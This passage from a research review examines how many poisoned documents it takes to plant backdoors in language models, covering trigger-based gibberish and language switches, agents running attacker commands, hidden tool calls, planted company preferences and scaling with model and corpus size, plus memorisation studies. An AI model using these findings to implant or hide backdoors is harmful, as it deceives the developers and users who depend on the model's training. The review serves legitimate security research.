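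Souly and colleagues varied how often a poisoned batch occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth) and how much of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). The attack needed more poisoned sequences when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. For a given share, spacing the poisoned batches further apart did not change the number needed.

That result is the basis for the paper's suggestion that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. The idea roughly fits the results, because denser batches reduced the number of steps only slightly. Four extra poisoned sequences in a batch that already has a hundred push the parameters in much the same direction as the rest, whereas in later batches they would act on a model that had already changed. On this explanation, the number of separate updates stays nearly constant, and the number of documents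 is a good measure of it only when poisoned documents are rare enough that few share a batch. They were that rare in the main experiment. At Pythia's batch size, a run of 12 billion tokens has about 5,700 steps, so few of 250 scattered documents would share one. Few would share one in a much larger corpus either, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the number of documents needed to rise with scale.

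But the number of steps needed is not fixed either. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues used batches containing only poisoned sequences, and four such batches were enough for a high success rate. They started from three checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and held the learning rate at its lowest value throughout so that it would not affect the comparison. The last checkpoint had seen four times as much clean text as the first, about 300 billion tokens against 73 billion, and learned the behaviour just as quickly. With Pythia's original learning rates, the result was similar but noisier at the earliest checkpoint. These results show that more training on clean text beforehand does not make a model harder to poison. The experiment did not test the effect of clean text between poisoned documents, since there was none.

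Souly and colleagues then looked for a formula to describe the success rate, using symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of mathematical operations for a simple expression that fits the data. For pretraining it produced

$$\text{ASR}(\beta) = (4.7\times10^{-3})^{\,0.37^{\beta}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $\beta$ is the amount of poison. With no poison the outer exponent is 1 and the success rate is about 0.5%. As $\beta$ grows the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The size of the corpus does not appear at all. In the matching formulas for fine-tuning it does appear, but so weakly that the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of its logarithm.

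The formula deserves less weight than its precision suggests. Souly and colleagues define $\beta$ as the number of poisoned samples. But the formula gives 14% at $\beta = 1$, 48% at 2 and 90% at 4, which matches the experiment with fully poisoned batches if $\beta$ counts batches of 1,024 sequences. In that case, the absence of a corpus term probably reflects the three checkpoints rather than a range of real corpora. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce a different formula.

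Further training on clean text weakened the language switch. After five fully poisoned batches near the end of training, the success rate fell slowly, roughly logarithmically, over the remaining thousand or so clean steps. Three other mixtures began with success rates close to 100%, which fell at different speeds over at least 1,700 clean steps. One fell faster than another at first but had the higher rate after 3,000 steps, so no single measure of durability describes them. The model's benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoor. On PIQA, for instance, it scored 75.6%, compared with 75.8% for the clean model.

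In the main experiment, the 250 documents were scattered at random, so the last one came on average within the final 0.4% of training and the behaviour had hardly any time to fade before the final test. Souly and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning on the correct behaviour nearly removed the language switch. Their main result is therefore about what it takes to implant a behaviour, and is compatible with the dilution view's prediction that the behaviour fades once the documents stop.

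### How much variation the results leave room for

"Near-constant" rests on only three counts. The true requirement could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and could differ between models within that range. It is possible to work out how steep a rise this would allow. Suppose that the number of documents needed grows as $D^{b}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. Simple dilution means $b = 1$ and a truly constant number means $b = 0$. From the smallest compute-optimal corpus to the largest, $D$ grew 21.7 times while the requirement grew by a factor of 2.5 at most, so

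$$b < \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 21.7} \approx 0.30.$$

Even at this limit, a compute-optimal model with 760 billion parameters, trained on 15.2 trillion tokens, would need no more than about 840 documents. So the practical conclusion hardly depends on whether the number is exactly constant.

The results are much weaker evidence about small models trained for a long time. With model size fixed, the clean data varied only fourfold, so the same calculation gives an upper limit on the slope of $\ln 2.5/\ln 4$, or about 0.66. Extending that from 40 tokens per parameter, the most that Souly and colleagues tried, to the 1,900 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gives a ceiling of about 3,200 documents. This is well below the roughly 12,000 that proportional dilution would require from the same starting point, but well above 250. Both ceilings assume that the same power law continues far beyond the experiments,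 and the points where the breakdown began suggest that the real slopes are gentler.

A related weakness of the main comparison is that model and corpus grew together. A larger model may learn more from each document, while a larger corpus weakens each document's effect, and the two could cancel out. The number of documents needed would then appear constant only because of the 20-to-1 ratio. Souly and colleagues accept that larger models may be easier to poison and that this may have contributed to their result. Their runs on half and double the data show that the amount of clean text has no strong effect of its own, at least over that fourfold range and in models of up to 2 billion parameters.

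In the same runs, the 600-million-parameter model with double data was trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data was trained on 20 billion. The smaller model broke down after 150 to 250 poisoned documents and the larger after 100 to 200. The larger model may have needed fewer, but the ranges overlap too much to prove it.

Another objection is that the result follows from the choice of trigger. SoftTalker, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that the size of the corpus should not matter if the trigger appears only in the attacker's documents. The earlier calculation for a perfect predictor supports this. The experiment was still useful because real models are not perfect predictors. A perfect predictor would learn the association from any number of documents, but 100 were too few for the real models, which could also have forgotten each document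 during the billion clean tokens before the next. The objection does limit the result to rare triggers, because a trigger that is common in ordinary text would have to compete with clean examples, and these experiments did not test one.

The scoring method for gibberish also favours the attacker. Any meaningless output counts, so the model does not have to learn a particular response. And average perplexity over 300 prompts is a looser measure than an attack success rate, because a very large rise on some prompts could raise the average above 50 even if others were unaffected.

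The organisations behind the study differ in how cautiously they generalise from it. UK AISI's announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, describes the requirement as 250 documents rather than a number that grows with model or dataset size, and does not discuss whether this would hold beyond the models tested. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to implant than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same doubt when assessing real agents. It accepts that the experiment makes attacks on training data more plausible, but denies that it shows 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated way of stealing data.

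### Other behaviours

Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on harder behaviours. Their main experiments tested whether an agent would run an attacker's command. In additional runs, they trained each model on its own compute-optimal corpus and varied the number of poisoned documents, much as Souly and colleagues had done. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, for a trigger that does not occur in ordinary text. The figures for the largest model come from the main corpus, which was also close to compute-optimal for a model of that size.

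| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

A trigger that can occur naturally, a certain kind of file path, had no effect at any of the three model sizes with 250 documents. With 2,500, it still had no effect in the finished agents at the two smaller sizes.

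The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't apply to every behaviour. These documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, which put the attacker at some disadvantage, but 2,500 of them contain slightly more text than the 250 there and still had almost no effect. The agents had also been through clean post-training before the test, which may have removed part of what they had learned, so the table reflects both how hard it is to implant a behaviour and how hard it is to keep it.

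It is unclear whether the number of documents needed for this behaviour is constant. With 50,000 documents, the success rate was far higher in the middle-sized model than in the other two, which does not fit either a constant number or a constant rate. Much of this difference may be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single training run. When Hu and colleagues repeated their main experiment on the 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds, the success rate for this trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

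An experiment on general preferences gives more support to the idea of a fixed amount, although it was not designed to test this. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one well-known company over a competitor, without a trigger. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then compared the probability each model gave to a statement praising the favoured company with the probability it gave to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without poisoned data gave the statement praising the favoured company the higher probability in 52% to 55% of cases.

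At the lowest rate, the preference grew with model size, from 3.0 percentage points above the clean model at 65 million parameters to 11.2 at 1.3 billion. But the larger models were trained on larger corpora, which contain more planted text at the same rate. The design allows comparisons between models that saw nearly the same amount of planted text at rates ten times apart.

| Planted tokens | Smaller corpus | Shift in points | Larger corpus | Shift in points |
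|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million parameters, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| about 560,000 | 150 million parameters, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| about 2.7 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million parameters, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| about 5.6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.01% | 18.7 |

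The larger corpus in each row is about nine to eleven times the size of the smaller one. In three of the four rows, the shifts for the two corpora differ by no more than two points, so the amount of planted text predicts the effect much better than its share of the corpus does. In the fourth row, the shift was almost five points smaller in the larger corpus, which may reflect some dilution. Model size and corpus size again increased together, so their effects could be cancelling each other out here too.

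This result matters because the company names, unlike an invented trigger, are common in clean text. However, the test questions closely resembled the planted ones, and direct comparisons of two named companies are probably much rarer in clean text than the names themselves. There were also many planted texts. Each was a short exchange of perhaps 50 tokens, so 270,000 tokens amount to more than 5,000 copies, drawn from only 40 different examples for each pair of companies.

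Researchers have also used fine-tuning, where runs take little enough compute to repeat many times, to test whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more, as it did in pretraining. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to make a hidden call to an outside tool, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor was learned, and their share showed no steady relation to success. But the number needed was not small. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the 90% success rate that counted as an installed backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data.

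Clean examples can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes sets of poisoned examples that produced no backdoor when a model trained on them alone, but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. The paper's explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature is the trigger, and clean examples with normal answers and no trigger make it clear. Similarly, in *SilentCall*, the clean data kept the hidden call tied to its trigger. Clean data can therefore teach a model when to produce the implanted behaviour as well as weaken the poison, although the clean text in a pretraining corpus is far more varied and seldom resembles the poisoned documents so closely.

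The required number sometimes changes when only the model does. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned by training a small set of added parameters while the original ones stay fixed. In both models, the success rate rose from low to high over a narrow range of poisoned-example counts, but that range began at a substantially lower count in the larger model. The evidence is thin, with one to four runs at each count for the larger model and a single run for the smaller, but it points in the same direction as the slight advantage of the 2-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiment.

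## The case that larger models need fewer examples

The number of documents needed in the gibberish experiment stayed about the same across model sizes, but each larger model also trained on a larger corpus, so larger models may still need fewer examples when the corpus size is fixed. Souly and colleagues note that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Other researchers go further and argue that models become easier to poison as they grow.

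The claim that larger models are more vulnerable can mean three things. A larger model might learn a planted behaviour more readily from the same training data. It might still do so when its training data has grown in proportion to its size. Or a more capable model might learn the behaviour more readily even if it is no larger. Evidence for one may not support the others.

A simple formula separates the effect of size from the effect of data. Suppose that the number of poisoned examples needed is

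$$n \propto \frac{D^{b}}{N^{s}},$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $b$ measures dilution, and $s$ measures how much more a larger model learns from each example. On a fixed dataset, any $s$ above zero means that larger models need fewer examples. If the data grows in proportion to the model, the requirement changes as $N^{b-s}$ and falls only if $s$ is larger than $b$. Nobody has established that the requirement follows such a power law, but the formula shows how experiments on fixed data could find a strong effect of size while experiments on growing data find none.

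### Fine-tuning models of different sizes on the same data

The early evidence came from fine-tuning, where researchers can easily give every model the same examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-following models, at 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They trained the models to judge whether texts were positive or negative, using about 500 examples from each of ten datasets. They poisoned 100 of these examples, around 2%, to make the models treat any text containing a chosen name as positive.

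The test used negative texts containing that name, from thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. The 3-billion-parameter model classified almost all of them as positive, more than twice the rate of the 770-million-parameter model. The 11-billion-parameter model's rate was about the same as the 3-billion model's, which was already close to the maximum. When all the poisoned examples had correct labels, which makes them harder for a human checker to spot, the smallest model misclassified only 24.8% of the texts, compared with 55.6% in the main run of that version.

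A second attack gave the opposite result. It was meant to ruin the model's output on any task whenever the name appeared, and Wan and colleagues tested it on 119 unseen tasks. Average scores fell by 36.9 points at 770 million parameters but by 25.0 points at 11 billion. So only one of the two attacks supports the paper's warning that larger models are increasingly vulnerable, and both were tested on just three model sizes from one family.

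Those limits prompted a much larger test. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned, and the models went through it five times. An AI judge scored the unwanted behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and the difference was the learned score. The researchers then fitted the regression

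$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_{\text{series}} + \gamma_{\text{rate}} + \beta \log N.$$

The first two terms account for differences between model series and between poisoning rates, so $\beta$ measures how the score changes with model size within a series. The table gives the results after the fifth pass through the data.

| Dataset | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | $\beta$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
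| Harmful QA | Passages from books | Helpful answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Sentiment Steering | Passages from books | Hostile answers to questions about one politician | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code Backdoor | Secure code | Code with a security flaw when the prompt gives a later year | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a rise of about 0.145 in the Harmful QA score, which has a maximum of 1. The first two trends are statistically significant. The third, for Code Backdoor, is in the same direction but is not significant, and Code Backdoor is the only one of the three datasets that plants a backdoor.

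The scoring method may exaggerate the effect of size. The judge gave higher marks to specific and persuasive answers, and the code score depended on the quality of the code as well as on the flaw. Bowen and colleagues scored answers this way because misuse requires both willingness and ability. But larger models generally write better answers, so their scores could rise more even if they didn't learn the unwanted behaviour more easily. Subtracting the earlier score does not solve this for harmful requests, because a model that refuses scores close to zero whatever its size. Bowen and colleagues suggest that size may also matter because fine-tuning strips away safety training more easily in larger models. They propose checking whether size matters more for harmful than for harmless behaviour.

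The experiment also measured how much each model learned from a given number of examples, not how many examples each model needed. Its lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, was more than 100 times the share of 250 documents in the gibberish experiment's smallest compute-optimal corpus. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found no consistent sign that the effect of model size weakens at lower rates, but they covered only rates from 0.5% to 2%. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model, and they think full fine-tuning would probably give similar results.

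They also fine-tuned four OpenAI models through the company's service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. But only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor to a moderate degree, at the highest poisoning rate. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the regression cannot include them.

### Gemma-2 and other exceptions

Google's Gemma-2 seemed to be an exception among the eight series, because its larger versions learned less of the unwanted behaviour. Bowen and colleagues singled it out only after seeing the results, and the lowest of eight noisy estimates is likely to be too low by chance. To correct for this, they used a Bayesian method that treats the eight slopes as draws from one distribution and pulls extreme estimates towards the average. After this correction, the probability that larger Gemma-2 models were less susceptible was 96% for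 Harmful QA and over 99.9% for Sentiment Steering, but only 64% for Code Backdoor.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, may explain why larger Gemma-2 models were less vulnerable. The smallest Gemma-2 model was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the trend may reflect an unusually vulnerable small model rather than unusually robust large ones. When the researchers left Gemma-2 out, the effect of size became significant on all three datasets after the fifth pass. This is weak support, because removing the only series with the opposite trend naturally strengthens the trend among the rest.

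*PoisonBench* (2024) found exceptions in other series too. It poisoned pairs of answers for preference training, so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular name. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, the attack success rate in the Qwen-2.5 series rose from 8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 78% at 14 billion, then fell to 54% at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 series, the rate fell from 67% at 7 billion to 12% at 13 billion. The rate also fell slightly with size in Gemma-2 and Yi-1.5.

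The results were more uniform when the trigger was meant to make answers less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions. With 5% of the pairs poisoned, the average damage was greater in the larger models of all six series that the benchmark covered at more than one size. These included Gemma-2, whose larger models had been more resistant in the other experiments. But the benchmark measured damage as the drop from a clean model's score, and a better model may have further to drop.

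*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports a steadier increase within one model series. When models were fine-tuned on poisoned examples of chip-design code, the average success rate of three attacks rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. Together, the fine-tuning results suggest that larger models often learn more from the same poisoned data, but the behaviour and the model series can matter more than size.

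### Why larger models might memorise faster

A larger model can clearly store more, but it is less obvious why it should memorise a text after training on it fewer times, since every model learns through small changes to its parameters. In November 2026, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy offered an explanation in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained transformers (the type of network behind nearly all large language models) of many sizes to memorise random strings of zeros and ones. These strings have no grammar or meaning, so a larger model could not learn them faster by understanding language better.

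The dataset contained 100,000 strings of 100 bits each. Some appeared far more often than others, with the string of rank $k$ drawn with probability proportional to $1/k$. The model predicted each bit from the bits before it, and a string counted as memorized once the model got 90% of its bits right. Storage capacity grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 bits per parameter in models with one layer and 1 bit per parameter in models with twelve.

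Larger models also needed fewer presentations of a string of a given rank. Within each model, rarer strings needed fewer presentations than common ones. Most presentations of a rare string came later in training, which suggests that the models had become better at memorising in general. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorization.

One experiment replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new strings after a single presentation, though it needed more on average.

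The number of presentations shows how quickly memorization sped up. Suppose that each presentation at training step $t$ stores an amount of information proportional to $t^{\beta}$. The total stored for the string of rank $k$ by step $t$ is then proportional to $t^{\beta+1}/k$. The string is memorized when this total reaches 100 bits, at a step proportional to $k^{1/(\beta+1)}$. Multiplying by the string's frequency gives the number of presentations it has had by then:

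$$n_k \propto k^{-\beta/(\beta+1)}.$$

The measured exponent was about $-0.7$ for the twelve-layer models and $-0.85$ for the one-layer models, so $\beta$ is roughly 2.3 and 5.7 respectively. Models with the same number of layers had nearly the same exponent whatever their size, but in larger models the pattern continued to rarer strings before levelling off.

### How attention and feedforward layers divide the work

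Attention in a transformer gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and the feedforward layers then process each position separately. In the proposed mechanism, attention identifies which string the model is reading, and the feedforward layers store how that string continues.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this division by swapping parts between saved copies of a one-layer model. After training on the second set of strings, the model had forgotten the first. They restored the feedforward layers saved before that training and kept the new attention weights. Without further training, the combined model predicted the first set better than chance. The feedforward layers had therefore stored information about particular strings, while attention had learned something useful for both sets.

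Other tests support the same account. A simple classifier given the output of attention could identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar strings the model was processing, with over 80% accuracy from early in training. It did much worse when given the output of the feedforward layers. The researchers also froze the attention weights at various points in training and trained only the feedforward layers on new strings. The easier it was to identify strings from the output of attention, the more accurately the model learned them. Models with attention switched off throughout failed to learn even the original strings.

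Once attention can identify any string, the model only has to store a new continuation. A larger model can pass more information from attention to the feedforward layers, which would explain its faster learning. A simplified mathematical model makes the argument concrete. Attention compresses the bits read so far into a short list of numbers $\hat\varphi$, and a memory compares this list with the stored summary $\varphi_\mu$ of each string. The probability of retrieving string $\mu$ is

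$$\pi_\mu = \frac{e^{\eta\,\hat\varphi\cdot\varphi_\mu}}{\sum_{\nu}e^{\eta\,\hat\varphi\cdot\varphi_\nu}},$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly retrieval favours the closest match. Longer summaries make it easier to distinguish one string from another. When the researchers gave this model new strings, it recovered faster if it had more attention heads, the parallel units that produce the numbers in the summary.

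### From random bits to ordinary language

The experiment reproduces a pattern already known from real text. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), earlier research has consistently shown that larger models memorise more of their training data and can do so after fewer repetitions. Because the experiment used random strings, better understanding of language cannot be the only cause of this pattern.

The training conditions differed greatly from pretraining, however. At half a bit per parameter, the largest one-layer model could store about 28 million bits, while the dataset contained only 10 million. A language model is trained on far more text than it can store, so rare information has to compete for space with grammar, common facts and general skills. Nguyen and colleagues say it is unknown whether that competition would strengthen or weaken meta-memorization, and propose adding controlled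 amounts of structure to the strings. The new strings also had the same length and format as the old ones, whereas planted text in a language model's training data is mixed with documents of every kind.

A backdoor also requires more than verbatim recall, because the model has to recognise the trigger in unfamiliar text and produce the behaviour there. Memorising one poisoned document would not guarantee that. Fast learning also does not ensure that a behaviour will last, since the model forgot the first set of strings.

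An earlier experiment with real text supports part of the explanation. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues inserted passages about invented people, places and events while continuing to pretrain OLMo models. They measured how much the log probability of the correct words in test sentences rose after each exposure. It rose more per exposure in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model.

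But models with more pretraining did not learn more from each exposure. Chang and colleagues compared checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and the result held when all three used the same learning rate. Meta-memorization would predict faster learning at the later checkpoints. The effect may have levelled off before the first of these checkpoints, since the earliest 1-billion-parameter checkpoint learned less stably than the later ones. In real text, there is good evidence that a larger model learns more per exposure, but not that learning keeps speeding up throughout pretraining.

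Larger models may also forget less between examples. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, adding examples of two tasks unlikely to appear in ordinary text. One task was to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens, and the other was a form of addition that used such tokens as numbers. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. They also did better on examples held back from training, so they had not just memorised the ones they saw.

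In small models, updates from ordinary text overwrote what the model had learned from one rare example before the next arrived. Huang and colleagues measured how similar the direction of these updates was to the direction that would improve the rare task, where zero means the two are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings from batch to batch, and less than 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Training on 100 examples every 100 batches taught the task less well than training on one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

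Their theory resembles the capacity threshold that Gu and colleagues found for facts. In a simplified model with room for $N$ features, training keeps the features that reduce the average loss most. Let $\mu_N$ be the value of the $N$th most useful feature of the common tasks, $\pi_r$ the frequency of a rare task and $\lambda_r$ the benefit of learning its main feature when the task does appear. The smallest model that can retain this feature has a size of

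$$N_{\text{crit}} = \min\{N : \mu_N \le \pi_r\lambda_r\}.$$

A smaller model will keep replacing the rare feature with a more useful common one, however long training lasts. This also fits the finding in *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) that most models trained on the same text are about equally accurate on common facts but differ on rare ones.

Slower forgetting and faster learning could both be at work, but neither explanation has been tested on only a few hundred examples. The lowest frequency that Huang and colleagues used was one example every ten batches, which still came to about 5,000 examples over a run of 50,000 steps. Each example was only three tokens long, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold at more extreme frequencies or in models trained for much longer.

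### When the training data grows too

Nearly all these results compare models trained on the same amount of data. Hubble also used the same amount of data to compare models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger model retained more. The gibberish experiment used more training data for larger models and found no clear change in the number of documents needed.

That flat result does not rule out an effect of size. If every compute-optimal model needed between 100 and 250 documents, then $b$ and $s$ differ by less than 0.30. The runs on half and double the usual data allow $b$ to be as high as 0.66, so $s$ could be anywhere from zero to almost 1. At the upper end, a model ten times larger would need about a ninth as many documents in the same corpus. The experiment cannot distinguish this from no advantage, although the points where breakdown began suggest that both exponents are smaller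 than these upper limits.

In the compute-optimal runs of Bordt and colleagues, larger models gained more from repeated benchmark questions, at least up to 774 million parameters, even though they were trained on larger corpora. This suggests that the advantage of size can sometimes outweigh the dilution of the repeated questions in a larger corpus.

Damage to general quality follows a different pattern. Halder and colleagues modelled it as $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. When they compared models at a training length set by a scaling law, both $C$ and the exponent $a$ increased with model size. With a higher exponent, the damage shrinks faster as the poisoning rate falls. Larger models could therefore be damaged more at high rates and less at low ones, but this is little evidence of how easily they learn a backdoor.

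### Greater capability without greater size

Developers often make a new model more capable than its predecessor without making it larger. In *PoisonBench*, the success rate for inserting a name ranged from 0.7% to 67% among models of similar size (6 to 9 billion parameters).

Capability does not seem to explain the difference. In the Llama family, the success rate fell from 67% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 43% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 18% in Llama 3.1. When the attack was meant to make answers worse, the two newer models were affected more than Llama 2. The newer models also differ from Llama 2 in training data and methods, so this comparison cannot isolate capability.

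Checkpoints of a single model give a cleaner comparison, because size and architecture stay the same while the model generally becomes more capable. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learned no more from each new fact late in pretraining than it did early on. Souly and colleagues found that a late Pythia checkpoint learned to switch languages about as quickly as an early one. Longer pretraining therefore does not appear to make a model easier to poison, though improvements from better data or post-training might have a different effect.

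### Which comparison applies to frontier models

The relevant comparison for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, depends on the stage of training at which the poison enters. For fine-tuning, the comparison on fixed data is the best guide, because a company adapting a larger model to a particular job does not usually need a larger dataset. The results of Bowen and colleagues therefore give some reason to expect a larger model to learn more from the same poisoned examples, although the exceptions make it unsafe to predict this for any one model.

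In pretraining, whether larger models need fewer poisoned documents depends on how much developers increase the training data as models grow. If they keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed, the gibberish experiment is the closest match. The survey of released models suggests that data often grows much more slowly than that, which is closer to the comparison on fixed data, where little dilution offsets any advantage of size. For example, if $b$ and $s$ were both 0.3, a model with 60 times as many parameters and twice as much data would need only about a third as many poisoned documents, whereas the number would stay constant if data grew in proportion to parameters. But developers of frontier models often do not publish parameter counts or corpus sizes.

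Frontier models are also probably far larger than any in the gibberish experiment, and post-training adds uncertainty. Hu and colleagues found that larger agents were more vulnerable when the corpus was held fixed, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after fine-tuning.

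## How often a text must appear before a model retains it

Estimates of how many times an ordinary text must appear in training before a model retains it range from one to more than a hundred. Much of this range comes from how researchers tested for retention, and the rest from differences in the model, the training and the text. As a rough guide, a large model rarely reproduces a passage that appeared only once in its training data and usually needs tens of copies to do so, but sensitive tests can detect traces of the passage after far fewer.

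### Inserted secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised a way to measure retention of text that a model has no reason to learn. They wrote a sentence with a gap, filled the gap with random digits or words, and added the result to the training data. Researchers call such a test sequence a canary. After training, they ranked every possible filling of the gap by the model's perplexity and noted the position of the real one. If $|R|$ is the number of possible fillings, the canary's exposure is

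$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}.$$

A filling the model never saw has a 50% chance of scoring above 1. Each further point halves the number of guesses needed to find the right filling by working down the list. For a nine-digit number, the maximum score is about 30, which means the right number ranks first out of a billion.

In one experiment, a network of about 600,000 parameters was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news plus one sentence containing a social security number. Given the first few digits, the network supplied the rest. The sentence occurred only once in the dataset, but training went through the dataset repeatedly. In a similar run, exposure, a measure of memorisation, rose sharply each time the network trained on the inserted sentence (the "canary"), then fell until the next pass.

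Larger datasets needed more copies. An English–Vietnamese translation model memorized a canary completely after four copies among 100,000 sentence pairs, and a single copy made the canary about a thousand times more likely than chance. Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, was trained on about a billion word sequences and needed 10,000 copies to reach the same thousandfold increase. Both models therefore needed about one copy per 100,000 examples for that increase, which fits the dilution view surprisingly well. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the models, the tasks and the number of passes through the data all differed.

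A canary can also rank first even if the model never generates it. In one run, the correct number had the lowest perplexity of all the candidates, but it began with 2, and the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) also uses canaries. It measures recovery separately from exposure, and uses exposure to detect slight effects that do not appear in generated text.

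### Copies, model size and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied text already in the training data instead of canaries. They took 50-token passages from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus used to train the GPT-Neo models, and prompted those models with the words before each passage. They counted a passage as extractable if the model reproduced it exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

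The share of passages that could be extracted rose roughly in proportion to the logarithms of the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450.

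These percentages are far too high for typical text, because the researchers deliberately favoured passages with many copies when choosing the sample. From a second, random sample, they estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile. To check how many passages a model could guess, they also tested GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of the first sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

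A second study from the same month, *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022), generated large amounts of text without prompts and counted how often stretches of training data appeared in it. A sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, as if the rate grew with the cube of the number of copies. This much steeper growth is not directly comparable to the logarithmic curve, which describes the share of passages that pass a test and so has to flatten out before 100%. A rate of spontaneous reproduction can grow a thousandfold and still be tiny. Even the repeated sequences appeared less often in the generated text than in the training data.

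### Passages that seem to need only one appearance

Models sometimes reproduce text that apparently occurred only once in their training data. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that 6% of the passages the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could reproduce occurred less than once in five million training examples. They examined such cases by hand, and nearly all had an explanation other than memorisation from a single occurrence. Just over half were templates whose variable part was already in the prompt. Another 21% differed only in spacing, punctuation or wording from text elsewhere in the corpus. The rest followed a pattern, such as a run of numbers, or strung together common phrases. Sometimes a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the passage could already complete it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also points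 to cases where models complete a text word for word although their training data never contained it in that form.

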